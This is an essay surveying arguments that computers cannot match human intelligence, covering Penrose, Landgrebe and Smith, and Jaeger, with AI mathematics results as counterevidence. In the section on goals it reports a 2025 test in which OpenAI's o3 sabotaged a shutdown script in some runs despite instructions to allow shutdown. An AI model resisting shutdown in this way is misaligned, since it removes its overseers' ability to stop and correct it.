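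This story assumes only that Ada can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and recognise what she is certain of, not that her mind is a computer. A being with a non-computational mind would reach the same contradiction, so the contradiction is not evidence that minds do more than compute. Chalmers concluded that people may well be sound but can't be unassailably certain that they are.

Ada can still be nearly certain that her axioms are consistent, perhaps because mathematicians have used them for a century without finding a contradiction. But a machine can be nearly certain of its own consistency on the same evidence, so near certainty doesn't distinguish Ada from the machine.

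### Quantum physics in the brain

Penrose believed that some physical process in the brain must do what no Turing machine can. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, since a conventional computer with enough time and memory can calculate whatever a quantum computer can. He therefore appealed to a theory, not yet developed, that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states until it settles into one. Penrose proposed that gravity makes it settle, in a way that no program could reproduce. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons and other cells.

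The main difficulty is heat, which destroys such combinations very quickly. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that in a warm brain they would last less than a trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. In 2024, researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and found that the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Microtubules may therefore play a part in anaesthesia. But the experiment didn't detect quantum combinations in them or a process that no computer could simulate, and few neuroscientists accept the theory.

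Chalmers doubted that Penrose's quantum theory would explain consciousness even if it were right. Penrose found it hard to see why carrying out a computation should produce experience, but it is equally hard to see why a quantum process in a microtubule should.

McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, read Penrose's books as arguing that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics.

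### Can a computer build something better than a computer?

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, used the theory of computation against Chalmers's argument for a singularity. He considered "super-Turing" systems, which could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as telling which programs will ever stop. His main argument was that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will never reach AI++, the level far beyond any human. He also argued that people are already super-Turing and AI is not, so AI can't even catch up with us.

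Chalmers gave four answers to Bringsjord in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The simplest is that intelligence isn't the same as computational class. Bringsjord didn't rule out that a mouse, an ape and Einstein are all Turing-level systems, or that intelligence could rise as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the mouse. If so, AI++ doesn't need to be super-Turing.

His second answer was that the theorem covers only a machine that works with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that controls instruments can also use natural processes. A Geiger counter, for instance, would give it a record of radioactive decay, which perhaps no Turing machine could print alone. That record would not help it solve problems, but if nature contains a more useful process that no Turing machine can reproduce, a computer with robotic tools might build a device that uses it.

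Chalmers also saw little reason to believe that people are super-Turing, since Bringsjord's case for this, made in other work, rested on arguments from Gödel. Even if people are super-Turing, their brains must be using some natural process that isn't computable, and nobody has shown why an artificial system couldn't use it too. The same answer applies to Penrose. On his theory, building machines that match people in every respect might first require a discovery in physics, but it would still be possible.

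### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 computers became very good at finding deep new proofs, which would be surprising if mathematical insight depended on something they lack. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that the model had solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for odd cases that break a general rule.

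Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the model's solutions. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, had a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He found that the model had used it in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. The model had learned the trick from human work, as a student of Sauer's might have, but it found new uses for it on its own.

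On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

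So the proof was a joint achievement, but machines don't always need that much help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, which supports Turing's remark that people err too.

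Two weeks later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere can also be deformed into it smoothly, without creases. The model found "exotic" spheres for which this is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem. The model also found a second route to the result. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that it uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had helped to define. In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

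These results refute the claim that machines can't make mathematical discoveries. One can still object that 17 million lines of code don't help anybody understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Torres makes a similar point, that the checks confirm the proof but don't explain it. But these objections are about understanding, whereas Penrose claimed that a lack of understanding would limit what machines could do.

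The results don't affect the logical argument, which is about everything that people could in principle prove. Every proof that Lean accepts follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. A program that listed all possible proofs, shortest first, would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if one exists, but the search would take longer than the sun will last. Lucas never denied this. His argument concerns one particular sentence for each machine, which the machine could be unable to prove even if it could solve every problem that mathematicians have ever posed.

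The checking of Alpöge's proof bears on whether people can simply see that a system is consistent. Some mathematicians worried that a flaw in Lean's logic might let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) responds that two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. That formal proof is "relative to set theory", so it holds only if set theory is reliable. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Mathematicians trust it largely because a century of heavy use has revealed no contradiction, and a machine can rely on the same evidence.

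## Is the brain too complex for a computer to model?

Penrose looked for an unknown physical process in the brain that no computer could reproduce. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think computers will never match human intelligence even if the brain contains no such process. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that mental events are physical events. But they argue that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can turn the laws of physics into equations that would let a computer behave like such a system.

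Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, direct this argument at artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean a machine that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with the problems of the human world. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
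2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

They conclude that a singularity is impossible too. A machine that set out to build a more intelligent successor would at first need people's help, and they think only an AGI could persuade people to help.

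Landgrebe and Smith claim that mathematics rules out AGI, just as it rules out a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. On their view, faster computers with more memory wouldn't help. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe don't expect one soon.

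### Seven marks of a complex system

Smith (2023), in *ChatGPT*, gives the Earth's weather and the traffic of Istanbul as examples of complex systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven properties that Landgrebe and Smith ascribe to such systems (Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*). Traffic illustrates most of them:

1. The system changes its own make-up. Electric scooters appear on the roads, and a description that covered only cars and buses is out of date.
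2. Its parts affect one another in different ways. Drivers make room for an ambulance but not for a taxi.
3. Several of the basic forces of physics act in it at once.
4. It is "non-ergodic", which means that averages over all its possible states don't reveal the path it will take. The average for all the world's children, for example, doesn't tell us which language one child will speak.
5. A supply of energy, such as fuel or food, keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
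6. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts. On match days, a football crowd becomes part of the traffic.
7. It is chaotic, so tiny differences soon grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith also say that what a complex system does next depends on its history, not just on the last step or two. This alone doesn't prevent a computer from modelling the system. In chess, a player may not castle if the king has already moved, and nobody can tell this from the position of the pieces, so chess programs keep a record of it. Programs can also add new variables while they run, as an online shop's software does when the shop stocks a new product.

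The lack of a stable probability distribution is a more serious problem. A program that learns from examples works best if new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. If it has learned how long journeys across Istanbul take, its estimates will be wrong on the day a new bridge opens. In a review with the same title as the book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI researcher Walid Saba describes a harder case, in which the program itself changes the mix, as when self-driving cars become common and alter the traffic they learned from. Neither programs nor people can make accurate predictions from past patterns that no longer hold. Istanbul's drivers will also misjudge their journeys on the first day, and will then adjust. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that a machine couldn't adjust as well.

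### What chaos prevents

Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) explains why chaos worries modelers. They usually can't solve the equations of a complex system exactly, so they approximate, and in a chaotic system a small error can ruin the result.

A very simple rule called the logistic map shows how widely this worry applies. The rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats the calculation with the result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then roughly 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02.

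A second run starts at 0.3000000001, one ten-billionth above the first. Each step doubles the gap on average. After about 33 steps, the gap is more than eight billion times its original size and nearly as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1, so the first run no longer helps predict the second.

Yet over a million steps, both runs spend about 20 per cent of the time below 0.1, 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. Nearly every starting value gives the same figures. A computer that rounds numbers to sixteen digits departs from the exact run within about fifty steps, but it still gets these percentages right, so it can reproduce the typical behaviour without predicting the exact path.

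Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. A person who hopes to live on as a computer program may need a copy of one particular brain, but an AGI needs only human-level intelligence and doesn't have to do what any actual person would have done next.

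Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the logistic map is too easy a case, because its percentages never change. But if the multiplier drifts slowly from 4 down to 3.2, the numbers end up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, which nobody would guess from the early part of the run. A computer that follows the drifting rule still produces the new pattern. Forecasts that rely only on past data fail when the statistics change, but a computer can still run the process.

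Simon adds that some computer systems may also have all seven properties. For instance, a neural network's parameters keep changing while it learns, and the path they follow can be chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program's output may resemble that of a complex system even if the program is not one. This difference may matter for whether a machine understands anything, but a machine whose output was as good as a person's would have the ability they say machines cannot have.

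### Two meanings of "model"

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the book shows at most that AGI is out of reach of present mathematics (Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*). To prove that no program can solve the halting problem, mathematicians suppose that one exists and derive a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof that AGI is impossible. They argue that each known kind of model fails, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having thought that no better kind would ever be found. Saba finds much of the book convincing but makes the same objection.

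Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break the conservation of energy, a well-tested law of physics, and they can't point to a comparable law that an intelligent computer would break.

Rapaport also doubts that an AGI needs such a good model. A hot-air balloon pilot doesn't have to follow every atom of the gas, and would fly worse by trying. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof provides, whereas Rapaport would accept cars that have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection, and that nobody can model even a foraging parrot well enough to reproduce how it masters a new situation. This makes their position easier to test, because it rules out a useful approximation as well as an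 exact copy.

Saba also objects that engineers can build things they can't model. An ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites its own instructions, even though no general method can predict what every such program will do. Developers built language models, for example, without equations for conversation, and had to test the trained models to find out what they could do.

Smith argues that ChatGPT is a simple system because it is a long mathematical function whose answers a computer "predicts" just by calculating them. In that sense, every program is a model of its own behaviour. The word "model" therefore has two meanings in this debate. It can mean something that lets engineers foresee what a system will do, but they can build capable programs without a model of that kind. It can also mean any program that behaves in the required way. In that case, Landgrebe and Smith have to show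 that no program could behave intelligently, and the seven properties of brains don't show that.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers, by contrast, used brain emulation to support the first premise of his argument for a singularity, that people will build AI before long. He reasoned that the brain is a machine and that people will one day be able to emulate it. He used "emulation" to mean imitating the brain's inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, so his argument doesn't require exact prediction.

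The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland summarises the answer from Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (Fjelland, 2024). They say that a brain is part of an organism, not a machine, and that nobody can model even the simplest organisms. Their example is an archaeon, a single-celled creature in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

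Biologists have made more progress in modelling cells than this suggests. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a computer model of a whole bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, covering all 525 of its genes. The model simulated the cell growing and dividing, and in 79 per cent of cases it correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly call it incomplete, because it didn't track every molecule, but it reproduced much of what such a cell typically does.

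In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out a plan for emulating a human brain. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software would trace every neuron and connection in the images, estimate how each one works, and run the resulting network. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that this would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if the model tracked only the firing of neurons, and about 10²² if it also tracked electrical activity along their branches. The fastest supercomputers have already passed the lower figure.

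Scanning and interpretation are much further behind:

- **Roundworm.** Biologists published a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, but they still can't reproduce everything the worm does.
- **Fruit fly.** In 2024 an international team mapped an adult's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple model, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of its predictions about the neurons that control feeding and grooming.
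- **Mouse.** In 2025 another team mapped one cubic millimetre of the part of the brain that handles vision, which contained about half a billion connections.
- **Human.** A brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped a whole one at this level of detail.

A wiring diagram also leaves out a lot, including how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that nobody is close to emulating a human brain. But the fly model is evidence against their stronger claim, because it made useful predictions about a brain while leaving out nearly all of its chemistry.

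Chalmers used brain emulation mainly to show that AI is possible in principle. He never thought that AI had to copy a brain, and he also discussed programs that learn and programs that evolve. Landgrebe and Smith reject every other route as well, partly because an AGI would have to cope with surroundings that are themselves complex systems. Simon replies that people don't cope very well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and that computer models, for all their flaws, are among the best tools people have. A machine can use these rough models too, and if they aren't good enough for coping, then people can't cope either.

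### Language models and the second edition

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book's first edition came out. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. It also discusses know-how, which they say AI researchers ignore. In their summary of the changes, they say the argument also applies to language models, because AI systems are pieces of mathematics that can't think, feel or will.

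In a 2023 essay, Smith argues that ChatGPT seems general because it responds to questions on any subject, but is really narrow. Its world is fixed by the text it learned from, much as a video game's world is fixed by its software. It did well on J. K. Rowling, who is written about widely online, but when asked about the Hungarian philosopher J. K. Nyíri, it invented three philosophers. Smith thinks that fixing such errors wouldn't make ChatGPT intelligent, because people evolved in a changing world and each version of ChatGPT is limited to a fixed one.

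Chatbots can now search the web, so they are no longer limited to what was online when they were trained. More importantly, a fixed program can deal with new situations. A pocket calculator's rules never change, yet it can add two numbers that nobody has added before. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were not in their training text either. Smith can still say that the systems didn't know what they were proving, but the book also makes a claim about what such systems can do.

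### Five minutes of typing

Landgrebe and Smith made their clearest prediction about conversation, which they consider essential to AGI. They argued that nobody could collect enough examples to train a neural network to respond suitably in any conversation, because after only a few exchanges a conversation could have taken more paths than there are stars in the universe.

The number of possible conversations is enormous, but a learner can still handle them if they share patterns it can find. There are more pairs of twenty-digit numbers than stars, yet a child can learn to add any of them from a few dozen examples. Language models have learned enough of the patterns in conversation to respond sensibly to sentences that weren't in their training data.

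Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, tested this in 2025 with a version of Turing's test. In each round, a judge had five minutes to question a person and a program side by side. The 284 participants, who were students and people recruited online, completed 1,023 rounds. The researchers told some of the language models to behave like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

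| Program | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the young person | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the young person | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without this role | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without this role | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without this role | 21% |

A program that judges couldn't tell from a person would score about 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored well above that, so judges picked it as the human more often than the actual human. But it needed the right instructions, the conversations lasted only five minutes, and ELIZA's score shows that some judges were easy to fool. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can't manage ordinary conversation.

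The book's harder examples remain useful tests. Fjelland recalls one about the length of a pause, which should differ between a memorial dinner and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, though typed messages hardly test this. In a passage Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail to understand puns. They were partly right, since in 2025 Alessandro Zangari and colleagues found that language models often still labeled a sentence a pun after the researchers had replaced the word that made it one.

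In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith added that chatbots can't keep up a conversation that meets people's more demanding psychological needs. The following year, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of their therapy chatbot, Therabot, with 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, much more than among people on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, but it suggests that a conversation with a machine can help people in distress.

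### Matching a crow

Landgrebe and Smith also say that no machine will ever have general intelligence "even at the level of vertebrates such as crows". They follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal acts intelligently if it responds suitably to a new situation without trial and error.

Crows do well by this standard, but not perfectly. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows tubes of water with food floating out of reach. The crows, which had already learned to drop stones, raised the water by dropping in objects that sank, and mostly ignored objects that floated. But they failed when the food was in a narrow tube and they had to drop the stones into a wider tube joined to it by a hidden connection.

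Machines can solve new problems far beyond any crow's ability when the problems are presented as text or images. AI systems have worked out the unfamiliar rules of most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. But a crow also has to find food, avoid cats and remember where it hid its nuts, all in the same day.

Researchers compare machines with animals in a virtual arena, using tasks such as finding food that has disappeared behind a wall. When Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested leading language models there in 2024, the models completed some of the tasks but did worse than children. Models have improved greatly since then, but robots still lack a crow's agility. The claim about crows is therefore undecided for living in a real wood, though it already looks wrong for reasoning about new problems.

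### Power without general intelligence

The book concludes that a singularity is impossible because AGI is impossible. This last step relies on the claim that only an AGI could persuade people to help it. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Landgrebe and Smith classify such models as narrow AI, so by their own standards a machine can be persuasive without being an AGI. However, winning a short debate is much easier than talking engineers into building a dangerous machine.

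Fjelland agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible but rejects their conclusion that there is nothing to fear. People may hand over control to machines that are not very intelligent, and lose the skills they would need to take it back. In 1995 the satellite navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The crew trusted it for another thirty hours, even after missing a buoy they should have passed, until the ship ran aground. Fjelland therefore suggests that Landgrebe and Smith change their book's title and remove its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

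## Does intelligence require a living body?

Landgrebe and Smith say that a brain is part of an organism, and that an organism isn't a machine. In the early 1970s two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, proposed a way to tell organisms from machines. They coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, to describe systems that continually produce their own parts. A living cell does this, while a car factory produces cars and buys its tools from other factories.

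Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, divides the work of a cell into three processes:

1. The cell uses food to build proteins, fats and DNA.
2. The proteins fold into working shapes, which many of them can do only in the right mixture of water, salts and other molecules.
3. The cell's membrane keeps that mixture right by letting nutrients in and waste out.

The membrane is made of fats and proteins from the first process, and the first process needs folded proteins from the second. If one process stops, the others soon stop too. A candle flame also keeps its shape by burning fuel, but it doesn't make the wick it needs.

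Varela and others built a theory of mind called enactivism on this idea. Enactivists hold that an organism's needs give its surroundings meaning. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium can live on it. According to *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology*, Maturana and Varela criticised Shannon's idea of information because they thought codes and messages exist only in an observer's description of a living thing.

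### Goals of one's own

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist who turned to philosophy, argues that only living things have goals of their own. He bases this on autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing keeps rebuilding itself. A cell dies if it stops rebuilding itself, so its first goal is to stay alive, and nobody had to give it that goal. A program gets its goals from people. Engineers train a language model to continue text, and they can switch it off, store it and reload it a year later without harming it. Jaeger concludes that programs only imitate agency, and suggests renaming artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry".

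Jaeger accepts that programs beat people at many well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs. But he thinks general intelligence also requires choosing goals and working out what matters in an unclear situation. He says programs exist in a "small world" where somebody has already defined every possible problem, while organisms live in a "large world" where they must first find out what the problem is. This is close to Dreyfus's point about the knife in the kitchen, but Jaeger adds that even a bacterium can manage in a large world, because it can tell food from poison.

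The bacterium is a poor example because the world it responds to seems smaller than a chatbot's. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, steers with about five kinds of receptor, all supplied by evolution, and doesn't respond to chemicals that don't affect them.

Evolution also complicates the claim about goals. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) shares much of Jaeger's view but points out that organisms have the values they do because natural selection eliminated creatures with other values. A bacterium didn't choose to seek sugar, just as a chess program didn't choose to seek checkmate. Jaeger could answer that a bacterium dies if it fails, whereas the program loses nothing. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a system with nothing to lose will pursue its goals less well, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 even though he had far more at stake.

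People also pursue goals that don't help them survive. A mathematician may spend years on a useless theorem, and a hunger striker may die for a cause. Metabolism may therefore explain how goals first arose without being required for every goal.

A machine might protect itself without any basic drive to survive. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has remarked that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This shows that behaviour like self-preservation can occur without metabolism, though not that o3 wanted to live.

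In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reject a sharp line between living minds and everything else. They define cognition as the capacity to sense, process and act on information, and treat it as a matter of degree. For example, a slime mould, a giant single cell without neurons, can find short routes between pieces of food in a maze. They place cells, lab-grown tissues, robots and teams of people and AI on shared maps according to features such as how complex their computations are. Large areas of these maps are empty, and they suspect many of the gaps are possible minds that neither evolution nor engineers have produced yet. Their definition can't refute Jaeger, who defines agency more narrowly, but it suits forecasts better because it concerns what a system can do.

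### The uses of an engine block

Jaeger also worked on a more technical argument with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Stuart Kauffman. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) starts from "affordances", the opportunities and obstacles that a creature's surroundings present. For instance, a step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry.

Objects have affordances that their makers never thought of. An engine block is made for a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts with its corners. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an engine block's uses in advance, and that one use doesn't follow logically from another. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) conclude that no one could use a theory based on sets to deduce how living things will evolve,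 because organisms keep finding new uses for what is around them.

Suppose a planning program has to open a coconut, and its only information about an engine block is that it is heavy and holds down paper. The program can't deduce that the block will open the coconut. It could if a programmer added that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues say that the program would then only be looking up a use the programmer had found.

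Roli and colleagues don't think a robot body would help. A robot moving at random might bump into the block and register that it is hard, but it wouldn't know that hardness matters here and the block's position doesn't. The difficulty grows with the number of steps in the solution. With four steps and 100 possible actions at each, there are 100 million sequences to try. A robot that could tell after each step whether it was getting closer would need at most 400 tries. Roli and colleagues say that it can't tell, because there is no sign of progress until the coconut opens, so it would succeed only by "blind luck".

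A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argued that people can't list the uses of an engine block either. They find a new use when they need one, using general knowledge about hard, heavy and breakable things, and the commenter said a machine could do the same if it had learned such knowledge. Learning systems often reach their goals in ways that nobody predicted.

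Roli and colleagues had expected this reply. They say that designers still limit what a learning program can find, because they choose its data, its sensors and the score it tries to raise, so any surprising result was already implicit in those choices. But such a result is implicit only in the sense that every novel is implicit in the alphabet. A robot's camera can record any scene put in front of it, including someone opening a coconut in a way the robot's designers never imagined.

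Psychologists test this ability by asking people to think of unusual uses for ordinary objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave the test to 256 people and three chatbots, with a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle as the objects. Judges rated the chatbots' ideas as more creative on average, though the best human ideas were as good or better. The chatbots' training text included many such uses, and they only had to describe them, so the result is weak evidence about whether a robot could carry them out.

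In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex used a program that repeatedly rewired a set of physical transistors and kept the versions that came closest to producing a regular oscillation. One of the winning circuits had become a radio receiver, and its oscillation came from signals it picked up from nearby computers. The program had exploited radio waves, an affordance that its designers' description of the problem didn't include. Bird and Layzell had still set the goal, so the case doesn't answer Jaeger's argument about goals. But it counts against the claim that an algorithm can only use properties that somebody has already defined for it.

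Roli and colleagues also write that a program's inputs completely determine its outputs, so that none of its actions come from its own history. Another LessWrong commenter replied that a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are such a history. Even a drinks machine that releases a can for every third coin responds to earlier coins as well as the latest one.

An organism's goals, actions and opportunities keep changing one another, and *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that no algorithm can completely capture how the organism picks out what is relevant. But an incomplete algorithm might still pick out what is relevant as well as people do, since people also miss things.

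### Something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto, whose argument about clocks and pixies concerned consciousness, also argue that programs lack needs of their own. Food matters to a hungry animal because its body is running short of what it needs. A robot with a low battery may drive to its charger, but they say the charge matters only to the people who use the robot. They call such machines "tin-can robots", however many sensors they have, because engineers made and joined the parts and the robot does nothing to produce them.

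Nasuto and colleagues at the University of Reading tested one version of the idea that living tissue would make a difference. They grew neurons from a rat's cortex on a dish of electrodes and connected the dish to a small wheeled robot. Signals from the robot's sensors stimulated the neurons, and the neurons' activity steered the robot. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system gave no sign of agency or understanding. They conclude that living neurons aren't enough, and that the missing element was a whole body organised to keep itself alive.

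The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The culture also lacked nearly all the structure of a rat's brain, and any of these differences might explain the result. In a separate experiment in 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues in Melbourne connected cultures of human and mouse neurons to the video game Pong. A culture received a predictable signal when it hit the ball and random noise when it missed. Rallies became longer within five minutes, though the improvement was modest. The cells were alive but had no body to feed.

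Bishop and Nasuto also rely on the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism differs from every mechanism because it produces everything that carries out its own production. They cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this property completely or lacks it, so engineers can't get closer to it by adding parts. Roli and colleagues, who admire Rosen, nevertheless report that other researchers have modelled his diagram of an organism in a computer program. Even if no machine can be an organism, intelligence may not require being one, just as a tractor can pull a plough without being a horse.

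Bishop and Nasuto discuss a related point about consciousness from the philosopher Ron Chrisley. A McLaren can win a Grand Prix even though it also needs a good driver. Likewise, a program may be part of a conscious machine even if it isn't enough for consciousness by itself. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes alone would then produce the consciousness. They don't claim that machines can never be conscious, because they accept that engineers might one day build the right processes from non-biological materials.

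### The traits that singularity writers leave out

Adriana Braga, who studies communication, and the physicist Robert Logan think that writers on the singularity reduce intelligence to logic. Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, list about twenty human traits that such writers ignore, and trace them all to a sense of self that no computer has. They admit that their choice of traits is subjective. The list mixes things people can do with things people feel:

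| Traits | Ability or experience? |
|---|---|
| Imagination, intuition, humour, judgement, wisdom | Mainly abilities, since others can assess an idea, a joke or a piece of advice |
| Emotions, passion, pleasure, joy | Mainly experiences, though they affect behaviour |
| Curiosity, caring, desires, aesthetics, values, morality | Both: a curious child explores and also feels curious |
| Purpose, objectives, goals, telos (an end that something strives for) | Both, if having a goal means caring about it as well as pursuing it |
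| Experience | Either, since the word can mean practice or feeling |

Braga and Logan often argue that computers lack an ability because they lack the experience that goes with it. They write that computers can't be curious because curiosity is an emotion that depends on brain chemicals such as dopamine. But in 2018 researchers at OpenAI gave a game-playing program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar scenes. It explored much more and beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that earlier programs had played poorly because points are rare in it. The program sought out unfamiliar things, which is the useful part of curiosity, whether or not it felt anything.

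Braga and Logan also doubted that a computer could create the surprising combinations that make people laugh. In 2024 Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz asked people and ChatGPT to write short jokes, and other people rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those of most of the human writers. Braga and Logan thought a smart questioner could easily expose a machine in Turing's test by asking whether it had ever been in love. GPT-4.5 later passed for human in most five-minute conversations.

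Their best evidence that feeling matters to ability is the case of a patient whose brain damage had removed all emotion. The patient's knowledge was intact, but the patient could no longer make decisions or act. This suggests that human brains use emotion to choose between options. Emotion isn't the only way to choose, since a chess program does so by scoring each position, but a score is much harder to define for a life than for a game.

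### Building machines the way life does

The biochemist Michael Denton had earlier contrasted organisms with machines in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a book in which several critics debated Kurzweil. An engineer makes a machine's parts separately and then assembles them, and a gear is the same inside the clock or out of it. In an organism, Denton argued, the parts depend on the whole. *The Primacy of the First Person*, another criticism of Kurzweil, refers to Denton's main example, protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds itself. The shape of each stretch depends on the rest of the chain, so nobody can work out the protein's shape one piece at a time.

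Kurzweil agreed that this describes most existing machines but denied that it sets a limit, because engineers can use biological principles in their own designs. He had made the same argument in his reply to Lanier, published on the website Edge, where he said that the brain uses chaos to recognise patterns and that machines could use the same methods.

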